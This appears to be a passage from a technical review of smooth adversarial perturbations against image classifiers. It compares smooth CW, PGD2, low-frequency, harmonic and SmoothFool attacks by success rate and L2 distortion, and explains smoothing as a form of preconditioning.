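| PGD2 | 1.00 at 1.71 | 1.00 at 1.80 | 1.00 at 3.63 |
| Smoothed PGD2 | 0.97 at 3.36 | 0.96 at 2.10 | 0.93 at 4.80 |
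| CW | 1.00 at 2.49 | 0.99 at 4.91 | 0.99 at 9.84 |
| Smooth CW | 1.00 at 1.97 | 0.99 at 3.00 | 0.98 at 5.99 |

Smoothing reduced CW's average distortion by 21 percent on MNIST and by 39 percent on both photograph classifiers. The success probability stayed the same on MNIST and Inception v3 and fell by one percentage point on ResNetV2-50, far too little to explain the lower average distortion there.

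On some photographs, however, smooth CW needed more distortion than CW. One of its largest perturbations was for a picture with stripes of flat colour. Zhang and colleagues explain that there are fewer ways to change such a picture smoothly. If each stripe has to change evenly, the attack is limited to little more than one colour shift per stripe.

PGD2 had a lower average L2 distortion than either version of CW on all three networks, and it never failed. Its average was 13 percent lower than smooth CW's on MNIST, 40 percent lower on Inception v3 and 39 percent lower on ResNetV2-50.

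On ResNetV2-50, CW also produced more distortion than I-FGSM, a much cruder attack whose sign steps are poorly suited to keeping L2 distortion low. CW's mean L2 distortion was 9.84 and I-FGSM's was 7.58, with the same success probability. Smooth CW's improvement over this CW baseline is therefore weak evidence that its perturbations are close to the smallest possible.

In *Walking on the Edge*, plain CW reached an average distortion of 1.70 on Inception v3, well below smooth CW's 3.00. Zhang and colleagues had lowered the learning rate to 0.01 and the initial weight to 20 for that test. PGD2's average distortion is nearly the same in the two papers, so the test conditions were probably similar.

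### Why smoothing each gradient made PGD2 worse

Smoothing had the opposite effect on PGD2, raising its average distortion by 96 percent on MNIST, 17 percent on Inception v3 and 32 percent on ResNetV2-50. The attack also began to fail on 3 to 7 percent of the images. Because the average leaves out failures, these increases probably understate how much smoothing weakened the attack.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the weak correlation between the smoothed gradient and the original one. Smoothing was strongest on MNIST, whose images have large areas of plain black or white.

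For a linear classifier, moving at an angle θ to the best direction multiplies the distance to the boundary by 1/cos θ. If the networks were linear, the increases in distortion would correspond to angles of about 59 degrees on MNIST, 31 on Inception v3 and 41 on ResNetV2-50. These figures are rough because they treat an average over many images as a single case and ignore the coarse choice of radii. Zhang and colleagues describe the weak correlation as a problem on some images, so the angle probably varied a lot between images.

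They conclude that smoothness has to be part of the attack's objective, and that filtering the perturbation is unsound even if the attack does it at every iteration. The table only partly supports this. Smoothing helped CW and hurt PGD2, but on photographs smoothed PGD2 still had lower average distortion than smooth CW.

Smoothed PGD2's lower success rate is unlikely to explain its lower average distortion. On Inception v3, it succeeded on 96 percent of the images with an average L2 distortion of 2.10, while smooth CW succeeded on 99 percent with an average of 3.00. If smoothed PGD2 had succeeded on another 3 percent of the images, they would have needed a distortion of about 32 each to raise its average to 3.00. The corresponding figure on ResNetV2-50 is about 28. Smoothed PGD2 was therefore better on most photographs by L2 distortion alone, although Zhang and colleagues also care about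 visibility and found some of its perturbations easy to see.

### Adversarially trained networks

The same six attacks were then run on adversarially trained versions of the MNIST network and Inception v3. The adversarial images used in training came from Step-LL, a one-step variant of FGSM that pushes an image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. After training, the MNIST network had an accuracy of 0.99 and Inception v3 had an accuracy of 0.94. The attacker again had full knowledge of both networks.

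| Attack | Trained MNIST network | Trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.15 at 4.53 | 0.06 at 6.40 |
| I-FGSM | 1.00 at 3.48 | 0.97 at 29.94 |
| PGD2 | 1.00 at 2.52 | 1.00 at 3.89 |
| Smoothed PGD2 | 0.99 at 2.94 | 0.69 at 7.86 |
| CW | 0.93 at 3.03 | 0.95 at 6.43 |
| Smooth CW | 0.99 at 2.39 | 0.75 at 6.22 |

On MNIST, smoothing helped CW more than it had before, raising the success probability from 0.93 to 0.99 and cutting the average distortion by 21 percent. That average leaves out failed attacks, which favours plain CW because it failed more often, so the fall in distortion probably understates the improvement. This was the only one of these white-box tests in which smooth CW had a lower average distortion than PGD2, 2.39 against 2.52. A finer grid of radii for PGD2 might have removed this small gap.

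On Inception v3, smoothing reduced CW's success probability from 0.95 to 0.75, so the attack succeeded on nearly 190 fewer images. Its average distortion was 3 percent lower, but that comparison means little because smooth CW failed so much more often. If smooth CW had also fooled the classifier on the missing 20 percent of images, but with an average distortion above 7.2 on them, its overall average would have been higher than CW's. The images an attack misses are usually the harder ones, so smooth CW probably had no advantage in distortion on this network.

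Zhang and colleagues call the MNIST result unexpected and do not explain why the two networks differ. The PGD2 results changed in the same way. On the MNIST network, smoothing raised PGD2's distortion by 96 percent before adversarial training and by 17 percent after it. On Inception v3, the increase went from 17 percent to 102 percent, and the success probability of smoothed PGD2 dropped to 0.69. Adversarial training thus seems to have made smooth perturbations relatively more effective on the MNIST network and less effective on Inception v3, regardless of the attack used.

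Inception v3's gradients may be part of the reason. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, examined an Inception v3 trained with Step-LL, apparently the same network. They found that this kind of training can teach a network to make its gradient misleading close to each image. The one-step attack used in training then produces weak perturbations, but stronger perturbations of the same size still fool the network.

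The perturbations from a one-step and a multi-step attack had an average cosine similarity of 0.13 on a standard Inception v3 and 0.02 on the trained network, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The trained network's gradient had a larger average norm than the standard network's (0.17 against 0.10), so it had not vanished. The trained network also made more errors on Step-LL perturbations computed for the standard Inception v3 (35.6 percent) than on those computed from its own gradient (26.6 percent). A white-box attack should do at least as well as one that uses another network's gradient, and when it does worse, gradient masking is a likely cause.

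This explains why FGSM almost always failed on the trained network while PGD2, which recomputes the gradient after each step, always succeeded. It does not fully explain why smooth CW failed, because Tramèr and colleagues found similar masking in MNIST networks, and smoothing helped CW on MNIST. Smooth CW may also have failed because the perturbations that still fool the trained Inception v3 are fine-grained. It can build such perturbations only slowly, especially at the smoothing strength used for photographs (α = 0.997). Repeating the attack with a smaller α would test this guess.

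The drop in success also weakens the main conclusion of Zhang and colleagues. They write that smoothness "comes for free" in the white-box setting, apart from the extra computing time, and that this is the first time to their knowledge. That is fair for smooth CW compared with their CW on the undefended networks. But the attack on the trained Inception v3 was also white-box, and there smoothness reduced the number of successes by a fifth of all eligible images.

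### When the attacker does not know the exact network

The transfer test with the edge-preserving blur covered all six attacks and a second, adversarially trained variant of Inception v3. An attacker who does not know the variant cannot test several budgets against it, so each fixed-budget attack used only one budget.

| Attack | Inception v3 with a bilateral filter | Adversarially trained Inception v3 |
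|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.77 at 5.13 | 0.04 at 10.20 |
| I-FGSM | 0.82 at 5.12 | 0.02 at 10.10 |
| PGD2 | 1.00 at 5.14 | 0.12 at 10.26 |
| Smoothed PGD2 | 0.95 at 5.13 | 0.01 at 10.17 |
| CW | 0.82 at 4.75 | 0.02 at 10.21 |
| Smooth CW | 0.68 at 2.91 | 0.01 at 4.63 |

The blur is a bilateral filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of nearby pixels that have similar colours. It was slight here, with standard deviations of 0.5 in space and 0.2 in pixel value. If the spatial figure is in pixels, a pixel in a flat area keeps about 62 percent of its own value and takes the rest from its neighbours. Such a filter leaves an even change intact but reduces a fine checkerboard pattern to about a third of its strength.

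That should favour smooth perturbations, and within a distortion of 5, smooth CW had a success rate of 67 percent, compared with 50 percent for CW. Part of that lead may carry over from the plain network, where smooth CW already needed less distortion than CW. Allowing distortion above 5 gave smooth CW almost no further successes, while about two fifths of CW's successes had a distortion above 5.

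Zhang and colleagues regard those extra successes as useless in practice because the perturbations are clearly visible. They think the filter removes some of CW's strong artefacts and the rest still fool the network. The margin of 0 may also have limited smooth CW, because an attack that stops right at the plain network's boundary can fail if the filter weakens the perturbation even slightly. A larger margin would have raised the distortion but might have let more of the smooth perturbations survive the filter.

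PGD2 fooled the filtered network on every image at an average distortion of 5.14, so none of the images that smooth CW missed required a very large perturbation, which makes those misses harder to dismiss. Smoothing lowered PGD2's success to 95 percent at practically the same distortion. This shows more clearly how much smoothness weakened the attack in this test than comparing the two versions of CW does.

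Against the adversarially trained variant, PGD2 succeeded 12 percent of the time and no other attack more than 4 percent, which is too few successes to learn much about smoothing. The distortions are also hard to reconcile with the published settings. PGD2 is listed with a radius of 5 in these tests, so its average distortion could not be 10.26. All four fixed-budget attacks have about twice the distortion they had with the filter. This might be because pixel values were scaled from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, but that is a guess.

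Tramèr and colleagues found that perturbations from an undefended network often fool the trained one, but their perturbations were much larger than those that had low success rates here. They changed each pixel value by up to 16/256, which gives an L2 distortion of about 32 on an Inception v3 input. Their error rates also cover randomly chosen test images, including those the network got wrong before any attack.

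## Why the smoothed attack found smaller perturbations

A restriction on the perturbations cannot lower the true minimum, so wherever smooth CW returned a smaller perturbation than CW, CW must have stopped above the minimum by at least the difference. On Inception v3, where the averages were 3.00 and 4.91, CW's perturbations were therefore at least 1.9 larger than necessary on average. (Each attack failed on about one percent of the photographs, which hardly changes this figure.)

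The argument does not depend on smoothness, since any attack that finds smaller perturbations than CW gives the same kind of evidence. Average distortion was 1.80 for PGD2 and 0.28 for BP on what seem to be the same photographs, so smooth CW also finished far above the minimum. We still need to explain why smooth CW came closer to the minimum than CW did, although neither reached it.

### The smoothed search can still reach every perturbation

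Exact smoothing has an inverse, so the equation $r = \hat s_\alpha(z)$, which Zhang and colleagues call a constraint, does not rule out any perturbation. They do not say this, but a short derivation from their equations proves it.

The matrix $\tilde W$ has the same eigenvalues as the matrix of the random walk on the pixel graph. The rows of that second matrix are non-negative and sum to 1, so multiplying a vector by it cannot increase the vector's largest absolute entry. Every eigenvalue ω therefore lies between −1 and 1. The matching eigenvalue of $L_\alpha$ is

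$$\frac{1-\alpha\omega}{1-\alpha} \;\ge\; 1.$$

None of these is zero, so multiplying by $L_\alpha$ undoes the smoothing. Row normalisation then divides each pixel by its entry in $s_\alpha(\mathbf 1)$, which is at least 1 − α, and multiplying by the same number undoes that too. With C for the diagonal matrix of these entries, the attacker can produce any perturbation r by choosing

$$z = L_\alpha C\, r.$$

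Smooth CW therefore has the same global minimum as the attack without smoothing. Their local minima also correspond one to one, because nearby values of z give nearby values of r and vice versa.

Plain CW uses the tanh variable instead of clipping, but this does not change the minimum either. If a value of x + r lay outside [0,1], moving it back to the nearest limit would reduce the distortion without changing the clipped image that the network receives. The best r for the clipped objective therefore always makes x + r a valid image, which the tanh variable can approximate arbitrarily closely.

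Zhang and colleagues' explanation of the striped photograph therefore needs a correction. With exact smoothing, the stripes make many patterns harder for the search to build but do not rule out any perturbations.

### Where the derivation is only approximate

On MNIST, the smoothing was exact up to numerical error. It still lowered CW's average distortion by a fifth, and that reduction cannot come from a better set of solutions.

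On photographs, the 50 conjugate gradient steps leave a small error, and the result is no longer exactly linear in z. The equivalence should nearly hold, but one cannot prove that the search can reach every perturbation.

Early stopping matters far more. The distances above show that neither search reached the minimum, and two searches that stop short of the same minimum can return very different perturbations.

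### Smoothing as preconditioning

Multiplying the gradient by a matrix to make a search easier is called preconditioning. In *Feature Visualization*, an article on synthesising images that strongly activate chosen parts of a network, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) explain that blurring the gradient is equivalent to ordinary gradient descent in different coordinates. In those coordinates, fine patterns are stretched and the search moves along them more slowly. This changes the direction and speed of the search without changing the minima.

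*Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) distinguishes this case from the use of coordinates that can describe only some images, which imposes a real constraint. By the derivation above, smooth CW is a form of preconditioning, although its inventors present it as a constraint.

The eigenvalues show how strongly it acts. Before row normalisation, smoothing multiplies a pattern with eigenvalue ω by

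$$\frac{1-\alpha}{1-\alpha\omega}.$$

The smoothest pattern (ω = 1) keeps its full strength. The roughest possible pattern (ω = −1) shrinks by a factor of (1 + α)/(1 − α), which gives the earlier factors of 39 and 666 for the alternating change in the dark pair. If each pixel is linked only to its four direct neighbours, a checkerboard-like pattern shrinks by this maximum factor.

Smoothing also shrinks much coarser patterns. In a large flat area, a ripple that repeats about every ten pixels in one direction has ω = 0.9. Smoothing shrinks it by a factor of 2.9 at α = 0.95 and by a factor of 34 at α = 0.997, the setting for photographs.

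A plain gradient step on z smooths the gradient twice, so the two smoothing factors multiply. In each step, the roughest pattern in r can grow about 1,500 times more slowly than the smoothest when α = 0.95, and about 443,000 times more slowly when α = 0.997.

#### A case where the detour costs time

For the dark pair of pixels in the previous example, the margin is 1, its gradient is (−3, 2), and the least distortion is 0.28. With λ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent without smoothing crosses the boundary in its first step, with a distortion of 0.36. The second step reduces the distortion to 0.29.

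With smoothing at α = 0.95, the search first raises both pixels together. This lowers the margin only slightly, and the distortion term soon stops the movement at about 0.35, still on the correct side of the boundary. The alternating change that would help most grows by about 0.0002 per step, and the search crosses the boundary after roughly 970 steps, at a distortion of 0.41. With enough steps, it would approach 0.28, the same minimum as before.

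For a linear classifier, smoothing cannot improve the search direction, because the gradient already points along the shortest path to the boundary. Any advantage on a real network must come from the network's curvature or from how the optimiser chooses its steps.

#### A case where it leads somewhere else

A curved boundary can have many local minima, and preconditioning can change which one a search reaches. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* illustrates this by minimising $(v^2-1)^2$ for each of two variables, x and y. Each can end at 1 or −1, so there are four solutions.

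Suppose the search starts at x = 0.1 and y = −0.04. With small steps, ordinary gradient descent takes x to 1 and y to −1. Suppose we instead write x = a + s and y = b + s, where s is shared, and run gradient descent on a, b and s. The gradient with respect to x now also moves y, so y soon becomes positive and both variables end at 1. The four solutions are still the same, but more starting points lead to the two where x and y are equal.

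Smoothing similarly links neighbouring pixels, so smooth CW may reach a different part of the class boundary from CW. That part could be closer to the original image or further away, and smooth CW did need more distortion than CW on some photographs.

Smoothing may help partly because gradients contain patterns that come from the network's architecture. Olah and colleagues report that pooling and strided convolutions, which reduce an image's resolution inside a network, put checkerboard patterns into the gradient. If such patterns add distortion but stop lowering the margin after a short distance, removing them would allow smaller perturbations.

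The results for PGD2 count against this explanation. Smoothing each gradient raised PGD2's average distortion on all three undefended networks, which suggests that the rough part of the gradient was mostly useful. Zhang and colleagues remark that high frequencies can be powerful for fooling a network. The comparison is not decisive, because smoothed PGD2 has no latent variable and smooths once per step instead of twice.

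Olah and colleagues were similarly unsure whether preconditioning only accelerated the search or also led it to different local minima. The ordinary search kept improving their images as they increased the number of steps exponentially, which suggested that it was merely slow. But preconditioning reduced fine patterns when they switched off every other method of suppressing them.

### How Adam changes the picture

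Smooth CW uses Adam rather than plain gradient descent. Adam divides each entry's average gradient by a running measure of that gradient's size, so its first step moves every entry by the full learning rate, however small the gradient is. If smoothing made every gradient 666 times smaller, Adam's steps would stay the same.

Adam therefore cancels part of the damping from the backward pass, but it cannot restore a pattern that a stronger one masks after smoothing. In the dark pair, the gradient with respect to z has the same sign at both pixels, so Adam's first step raises both by 0.1. Without smoothing, the first step would raise one and lower the other, which is almost the best direction.

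The smoothing from z to r comes after Adam's step, so Adam cannot cancel it. But smooth CW could still build fine patterns of a useful size fairly quickly, even though smoothing at α = 0.997 shrinks an alternating pattern by a factor of 666, provided that the gradients kept pointing in that direction. If Adam moved an alternating pattern in z by 0.1 per step for 40 steps, the pattern would reach an amplitude of 4. After smoothing, 0.006 would remain, or about 1.5 grey levels, which is as large as the average change per value in smooth CW's results.

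Adam therefore makes it hard to predict from the equations alone how smooth CW will move. The same team's results from running plain CW with different settings are stronger evidence.

### Plain CW with better settings

The table compares the Inception v3 settings and results in *Smooth adversarial examples* with those Zhang and colleagues published in *Walking on the Edge* nine months after the first preprint. "Weight" is the initial weight on the classification loss.

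| Attack | Learning rate | Weight | Steps | Rounding | Success | Average distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW, *Smooth adversarial examples* | 0.1 | 100 | not stated | none described | 0.99 | 4.91 |
| Smooth CW | 0.1 | 100 | not stated | none described | 0.99 | 3.00 |
| CW, *Walking on the Edge* | 0.01 | 20 | 5 × 20 | yes | 1.00 | 1.70 |
| The same | 0.01 | 20 | 5 × 20 | no | 1.00 | 1.37 |
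| CW, *Walking on the Edge* | 0.01 | 1 | 1 × 100 | yes | 0.97 | 2.57 |
| The same | 0.01 | 1 | 1 × 100 | no | 1.00 | 1.87 |

Without smoothing, CW's average distortion fell to about a third of its earlier value, well below smooth CW's. Even the version with a single weight for all photographs did better than smooth CW, although with rounding it failed on 3 percent of them.

The row without rounding is the natural comparison, since *Smooth adversarial examples* describes no rounding. The PGD2 results leave some doubt, because *Smooth adversarial examples* reports an average of 1.80, which is closer to the 1.85 that *Walking on the Edge* reports with rounding than to the 1.11 it reports without. The two papers may also have used different radii. CW's average is below 3.00 with or without rounding.

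A longer search does not seem to be the reason for the improvement. The extra time that smooth CW spends on smoothing suggested about 200 steps per image in the first set of tests. CW itself took 47 seconds per image in those tests and 1.53 seconds for 100 steps in *Walking on the Edge*, which would mean about 3,000 steps if the computers and batch sizes were the same. Both estimates are above 100 steps.

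The learning rate is a more likely cause. In the tanh form, Adam's first step at a rate of 0.1 changes a mid-grey value by about 0.05, or 13 grey levels. For a photograph whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this step has an L2 norm of about 19, compared with about 1.9 at a rate of 0.01. At the higher rate, much of CW's search goes to undoing the first step. The journal article calls the function a sigmoid, and if Zhang and colleagues used the standard one, both norms are half as large.

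The initial weight probably contributed. If the search halves the weight after each success, five attempts that start at 100 end at 6.25, and five that start at 20 end at 1.25. A large weight can make short runs overshoot. For their CW runs of 100 steps, Rony and colleagues tried five learning rates with seven weights and kept the best combination. Their averages, on different photographs, were also well below 3.00.

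*Walking on the Edge* changed the rate and the weight together, so its results do not separate their effects. They do show that, without smoothing, an attack can reduce distortion much more than smooth CW did.

#### The same comparison on MNIST

The evidence from MNIST is weaker. Plain CW reached an average distortion of 1.94 in *Walking on the Edge*. In the earlier tests, plain CW averaged 2.49 and smooth CW averaged 1.97. All three runs succeeded on every image. The two networks have the same layers and accuracy, and PGD2's average distortions on them are nearly equal, at 1.74 and 1.71.

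Here the learning rate rose from 0.1 to 0.5, and the initial weight fell from 15 to 1. A high rate probably does less harm on MNIST because the tanh variable hardly moves pixel values that are almost black or white. The earlier tests also required a margin of 1 between the logits, and *Walking on the Edge* does not list its margin. Without that requirement, smooth CW might have done better than 1.97. The MNIST results show that plain CW can match the published result for smooth CW, but they don't rule out that smoothing would improve a well-tuned CW.

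### The explanations from Zhang and colleagues

The March 2019 preprint by Zhang and colleagues gives no reason for the lower distortion. The journal version adds that the smoothing adapts to the image, whereas an earlier attack whose smoothing did not adapt needed about three times as much distortion as before.

This may explain why their kind of smoothing does less harm than others. A search that favours changes along the shapes in a picture could find useful perturbations sooner than one that favours the same coarse patterns everywhere. But following the image cannot explain a distortion below that of a well-solved attack without smoothing, and PGD2 got worse with the same smoothing.

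Their other explanation, which concerns Adam, is for why PGD2 beat CW, but it may also help explain why smoothing improved CW. They cite Loshchilov and Hutter's work on how Adam handles squared L2 penalties, the form that CW's distortion term takes. Adam adds this term's gradient to the classification loss's gradient before rescaling the sum, so the pull back towards the original image depends on how large the classification gradients have recently been.

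For example, suppose a single pixel value has to move 0.08 to reach the boundary, the margin falls by 5 per unit moved, and Adam uses a learning rate of 0.1 and its standard settings otherwise. The first step moves the value by 0.1, just past the boundary, so the classification loss is zero and only the distortion term contributes to the gradient.

With λ = 100, the first gradient is 500, while the gradient pulling the value back is only 0.2. Adam's running averages still contain the large outward gradient, so the value keeps moving away and reaches about 0.52 after 20 steps. CW would keep the image from the first step, and the other 19 steps would not improve on it. With λ = 1, the value starts moving back after seven steps, at 0.28, and crosses back over the boundary on the nineteenth step.

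This explanation fits both the improvement with a lower initial weight and PGD2's lead over CW, since PGD2 uses neither Adam nor a distortion penalty. Smoothing could reduce the problem in CW by averaging out some of the unnecessary differences that Adam creates between neighbouring entries. That would explain why smoothing helped CW and hurt PGD2. This is probably the best available explanation, but no experiment has tested it directly.

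### The missing experiments

Smooth CW adds smoothing to the baseline CW attack and also replaces its tanh variable with clipping. Setting α to 0 would remove the smoothing and keep the clipping, but *Smooth adversarial examples* does not report this control. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the change of variable, which also changes the effect of a learning rate of 0.1.

Zhang and colleagues also don't report smooth CW with the settings from *Walking on the Edge*, a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight of 20. If smoothing mainly compensates for a high learning rate and a large weight, most of its advantage should disappear with these settings, but some should remain if smoothing leads the search to closer parts of the boundary.

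A harder test would apply image-guided smoothing to a stronger attack. *Walking on the Edge* runs DDN and BP only without smoothing, and no published work appears to test smoothing on either attack or on a later solver. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, from February 2026, cites smooth CW as related work, but its experiments vary the norm that limits the perturbation.

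DDN would be a useful test case because, like PGD2, it normalises each gradient and has no distortion penalty. Smoothing its gradients would probably raise its distortion, as it did for PGD2. The effect of adding a latent variable is harder to predict, but DDN would have much less room to improve than CW had, since it already finds far smaller perturbations than CW does on Inception v3.

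## What low-frequency and other smoothness constraints cost

Smooth CW can in principle produce any perturbation, so its results do not show how much a true smoothness constraint lowers success probability or raises distortion. Other attacks exclude some perturbations, either completely or in practice, by allowing only low-frequency waves, only functions without edges, or only steps along blurred gradients. Unlike image-guided smoothing, these constraints do not depend on where the image's edges are.

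### The price for a linear classifier

Suppose a linear classifier has margin m with gradient g, and an attack moves a distance s at an angle θ to −g, the best direction. The margin falls by $s\|g\|_2\cos\theta$, so the attack reaches the boundary at

$$s = \frac{m}{\|g\|_2\cos\theta} = \frac{d^*(x)}{\cos\theta}.$$

The constraint multiplies the minimum distortion by 1/cos θ. With w = (3, 4) and a margin of 10, the minimum distortion without the constraint is 2. If the attack may change only the first value, cos θ is 3/5 and the minimum distortion rises to 2/0.6 ≈ 3.33.

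Most constraints allow many directions. If an attack can use any linear combination of a fixed set of patterns, its best direction is the projection of −g onto the space they span. Then cos²θ is the share of the gradient's energy (its squared length) that lies in this space. A constraint that keeps a quarter of the energy doubles the distortion.

The increase in distortion depends on the gradient as much as on the constraint. Requiring two pixels to change by the same amount raises the distortion only from 2 to 2.02 when the gradient is w = (3, 4). For the dark pair of pixels with gradient (−3, 2) and margin 1, the same requirement raises it from 0.28 to 1.41, a factor of five.

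### Only slow waves

*Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018) restricts the perturbation to low frequencies using the discrete cosine transform, which writes each colour channel of d by d pixels as a sum of d² cosine waves. The attack keeps only the rd by rd waves with the lowest frequencies, where the attacker chooses the fraction r, and sets the coefficients of the rest to zero. In the white-box version, CW searches over the remaining coefficients. At each step, it applies the transform to the gradient and drops the high-frequency terms.

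For images 224 pixels wide and r = 1/8, each channel keeps 28 by 28 waves, and the highest-frequency wave repeats roughly every 16 pixels. The transform preserves L2 norms, so the mean squared errors that Guo and colleagues report convert directly to L2 distortions.

| r | Free coefficients | Mean squared error | Equivalent L2 distortion | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain CW) | 150,528 | 0.0000278 | 2.05 | 100% |
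| 1/8 | 2,352 | 0.0000694 | 3.23 | 100% |
| 1/16 | 588 | 0.000161 | 4.92 | 95.5% |
| 1/32 | 147 | 0.000156 | 4.85 | 56.0% |

This is the attack that, according to Zhang and colleagues, needed three times as much distortion with smoothing. Guo and colleagues do write "roughly 3 times larger", but they mean the mean squared error, and the exact ratio is 2.5. In L2 distortion, the increase is a factor of about 1.6. (The conversion takes the root of an average, so the ratio of average distortions could differ slightly.)

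The last row shows a slightly smaller error than the row above it, although the constraint is tighter. The average probably leaves out failed attacks, and with r = 1/32 the attack failed on 44 percent of the images, presumably the harder ones.

Keeping only the lowest-frequency one in 64 waves multiplies the distortion by 1.6, which means, in the linear approximation, that those waves hold about 40 percent of the gradient's energy. If the energy were spread evenly over all waves, the same constraint would multiply the distortion by eight.

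The strength of the unconstrained attack also matters. Plain CW changed values by about 1.3 grey levels here, and the version with r = 1/8 changed them by 2.1, still less than the 2.4 for plain CW on Inception v3 in *Smooth adversarial examples*. That weaker baseline may explain why smoothing lowered distortion there and raised it here, though the networks and images also differ. Neither paper tests both kinds of smoothing on the same network.

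### Functions without edges

Heng, Zhou and Jiang (2018), in *Harmonic Adversarial Attack Method*, allow far fewer perturbations. They treat the perturbation as a function h of a pixel's position (u, v) and require

$$\frac{\partial^2 h}{\partial u^2} + \frac{\partial^2 h}{\partial v^2} = 0.$$

Functions with this property are called harmonic. An edge detector that computes this sum, called the Laplacian, finds no edges in them. Harmonic functions are easy to make, because the real part of any polynomial, sine or exponential of the complex number u + iv is harmonic. For example, the real part of (u + iv)² is u² − v².

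The attack has only a few parameters: the coefficients of such a function, plus a rotation, a scaling and a shift of the coordinates. At each step, it rescales h to run from −1 to 1, multiplies it by a chosen strength and adds it to the image. It then uses the gradient of the true class's log-probability to update the parameters, and stops when the label changes.

The attack may scale the two axes by different factors, which breaks the construction. For example, u² − v², whose Laplacian is 0, can become 4u² − v², whose Laplacian is 6. The perturbation is then still very smooth but no longer harmonic.

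The experimenter chooses the attack's strength, so the attack does not minimize the perturbation. Heng and colleagues tried strengths from 1 to 24 grey levels. For u² − v², a strength of 24 gives a root-mean-square change of about 10 levels, nearly five times that of the cosine attack with r = 1/8. They compare image quality and transfer rather than minimum distortion, so their results do not show how much extra L2 distortion the smoothness constraint requires. The increase is probably large, because so few parameters can match only a small part of a typical gradient.

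### SmoothFool

Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues (2019), in *SmoothFool*, do aim for a small L2 distortion. Their method builds on DeepFool, which repeatedly applies the linear formula for the nearest class boundary. Starting from the original image, SmoothFool repeats these steps until the label changes:

1. Run DeepFool from the current image x to find a nearby misclassified image x′.
2. Compute w, the gradient at x′ of the new class's logit minus the old class's logit. This vector is perpendicular to the boundary there.
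3. Blur w with a Gaussian filter of standard deviation σ pixels to get a smooth direction $\tilde w$.
4. Move along $\tilde w$ just far enough to reach the flat surface through x′ that is perpendicular to w:

$$r = \frac{w \cdot (x' - x)}{w \cdot \tilde w}\,\tilde w.$$

5. If any pixel value leaves [0,1], reduce the perturbation around that pixel, using the same blur to spread the correction to its neighbours. Repeat until every value is valid.

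The last step spreads each correction because ordinary clipping would cut back single pixels and leave sharp jumps in the perturbation. The length of r in step 4 is the distance to the flat surface divided by cos θ, where θ is now the angle between w and its blurred version. More blurring usually widens this angle and so lengthens r. A network's boundary is curved, so adding r once may not cross it.

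#### How often it succeeds

Dabouei and colleagues measured how far they could increase σ before the attack's fooling rate fell below a given level on any network they tested. The attack fooled every network on all images up to σ = 4.1 on MNIST, 8.4 on CIFAR-10 and 19.3 on ImageNet. The fooling rate was still 20 percent at σ = 7.8, 124 and 165, respectively.

On CIFAR-10, the attack fooled the network on 50 percent of the images at σ = 32.8, slightly more than the width of the images. A blur this wide leaves little more than one shift per colour channel, so these images were misclassified after little more than a change of tint. The effect varies by class. At σ = 100, the attack fooled a CIFAR-10 network called VGG-F on 52 percent of the birds but only 6.5 percent of the cars.

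For a linear classifier with no limits on pixel values, any direction that isn't perpendicular to the gradient eventually reaches the decision boundary. The failures at large σ therefore probably occur where the required step would push too many pixels outside [0,1].

#### How much distortion it needs

At σ = 2, both DeepFool and SmoothFool fooled every network on more than 99.9 percent of the images, so failures hardly affect the averages.

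| Dataset | Network | DeepFool | SmoothFool | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Two-layer network | 1.17 | 1.76 | 1.5 |
| MNIST | LeNet | 1.23 | 2.32 | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-F | 0.19 | 1.60 | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 0.21 | 1.60 | 7.6 |
| ImageNet | VGG16 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 2.3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-101 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 2.0 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 2.0 |
| ImageNet | DenseNet-161 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 2.0 |
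| ImageNet | Inception v3 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 1.1 |

Dabouei and colleagues write that SmoothFool's perturbations are only 1.8 times as large as DeepFool's. That matches the average over the ImageNet networks, but on CIFAR-10 the ratio is about 8. A two-pixel blur covers more of a 32-pixel image than of a photograph, which may partly explain the higher ratio. Image size can't be the full explanation, because MNIST images are even smaller and their ratios are below 2.

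These constraints weaken attacks on Inception v3 far less than attacks on the other networks here. Image-guided smoothing also weakened PGD2 less on Inception v3 than on ResNetV2-50. Inception v3's gradients may contain more smooth patterns than those of the ResNets, in which case results from this network alone understate how much smoothness constraints usually weaken attacks.

SmoothFool's perturbations were much smoother than DeepFool's. Dabouei and colleagues measure roughness by subtracting a slightly blurred copy (σ = 1) from the perturbation and dividing the energy of the remainder by that of the whole perturbation. On the ImageNet networks, this ratio was 66 to 87 percent for DeepFool and 3.5 to 5.1 percent for SmoothFool.

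They also tested an attack that adds a roughness penalty to the loss. On ImageNet, it fooled the networks on only 58 to 66 percent of images, with distortions between 3.5 and 5.1. Its objective contains no distortion term, so large perturbations are to be expected. Its low success rate fits the view of Zhang and colleagues that a penalty is a poor way to get smoothness.

### What smoothness buys

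Researchers accept higher distortion in these attacks because they expect smooth perturbations to survive denoising and fool networks the attacker has not seen. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which the attacker does not know the full system.

Dabouei and colleagues ran SmoothFool on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with several defences. The attacks used no information about the defences, so this is closer to a transfer test than to the white-box test they present it as. Against a learned denoiser, DeepFool succeeded on 11 percent of the images and SmoothFool with σ = 5 on 66 percent. Against adversarial training with PGD, the figures were 12 and 73 percent. The larger size of SmoothFool's perturbations could explain much of this difference. On the same network without defences, they were already almost eight times as large as DeepFool's at σ = 2, and the test did not include DeepFool perturbations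 scaled up to the same size.

In their black-box transfer test on ImageNet, the largest change to any value was 16 grey levels for every perturbation. Perturbations computed for VGG16 fooled ResNet-101 on 12.6 percent of the images without smoothing and 20.7 percent with σ = 10. For Inception v3, the rate rose from 8.9 to 15.3 percent. However, a smooth perturbation tends to have more values close to its peak, so it can have higher L2 distortion at the same peak. At nearly equal L2 distortion, image-guided smoothing slightly lowered PGD2's success against the blurred Inception v3.

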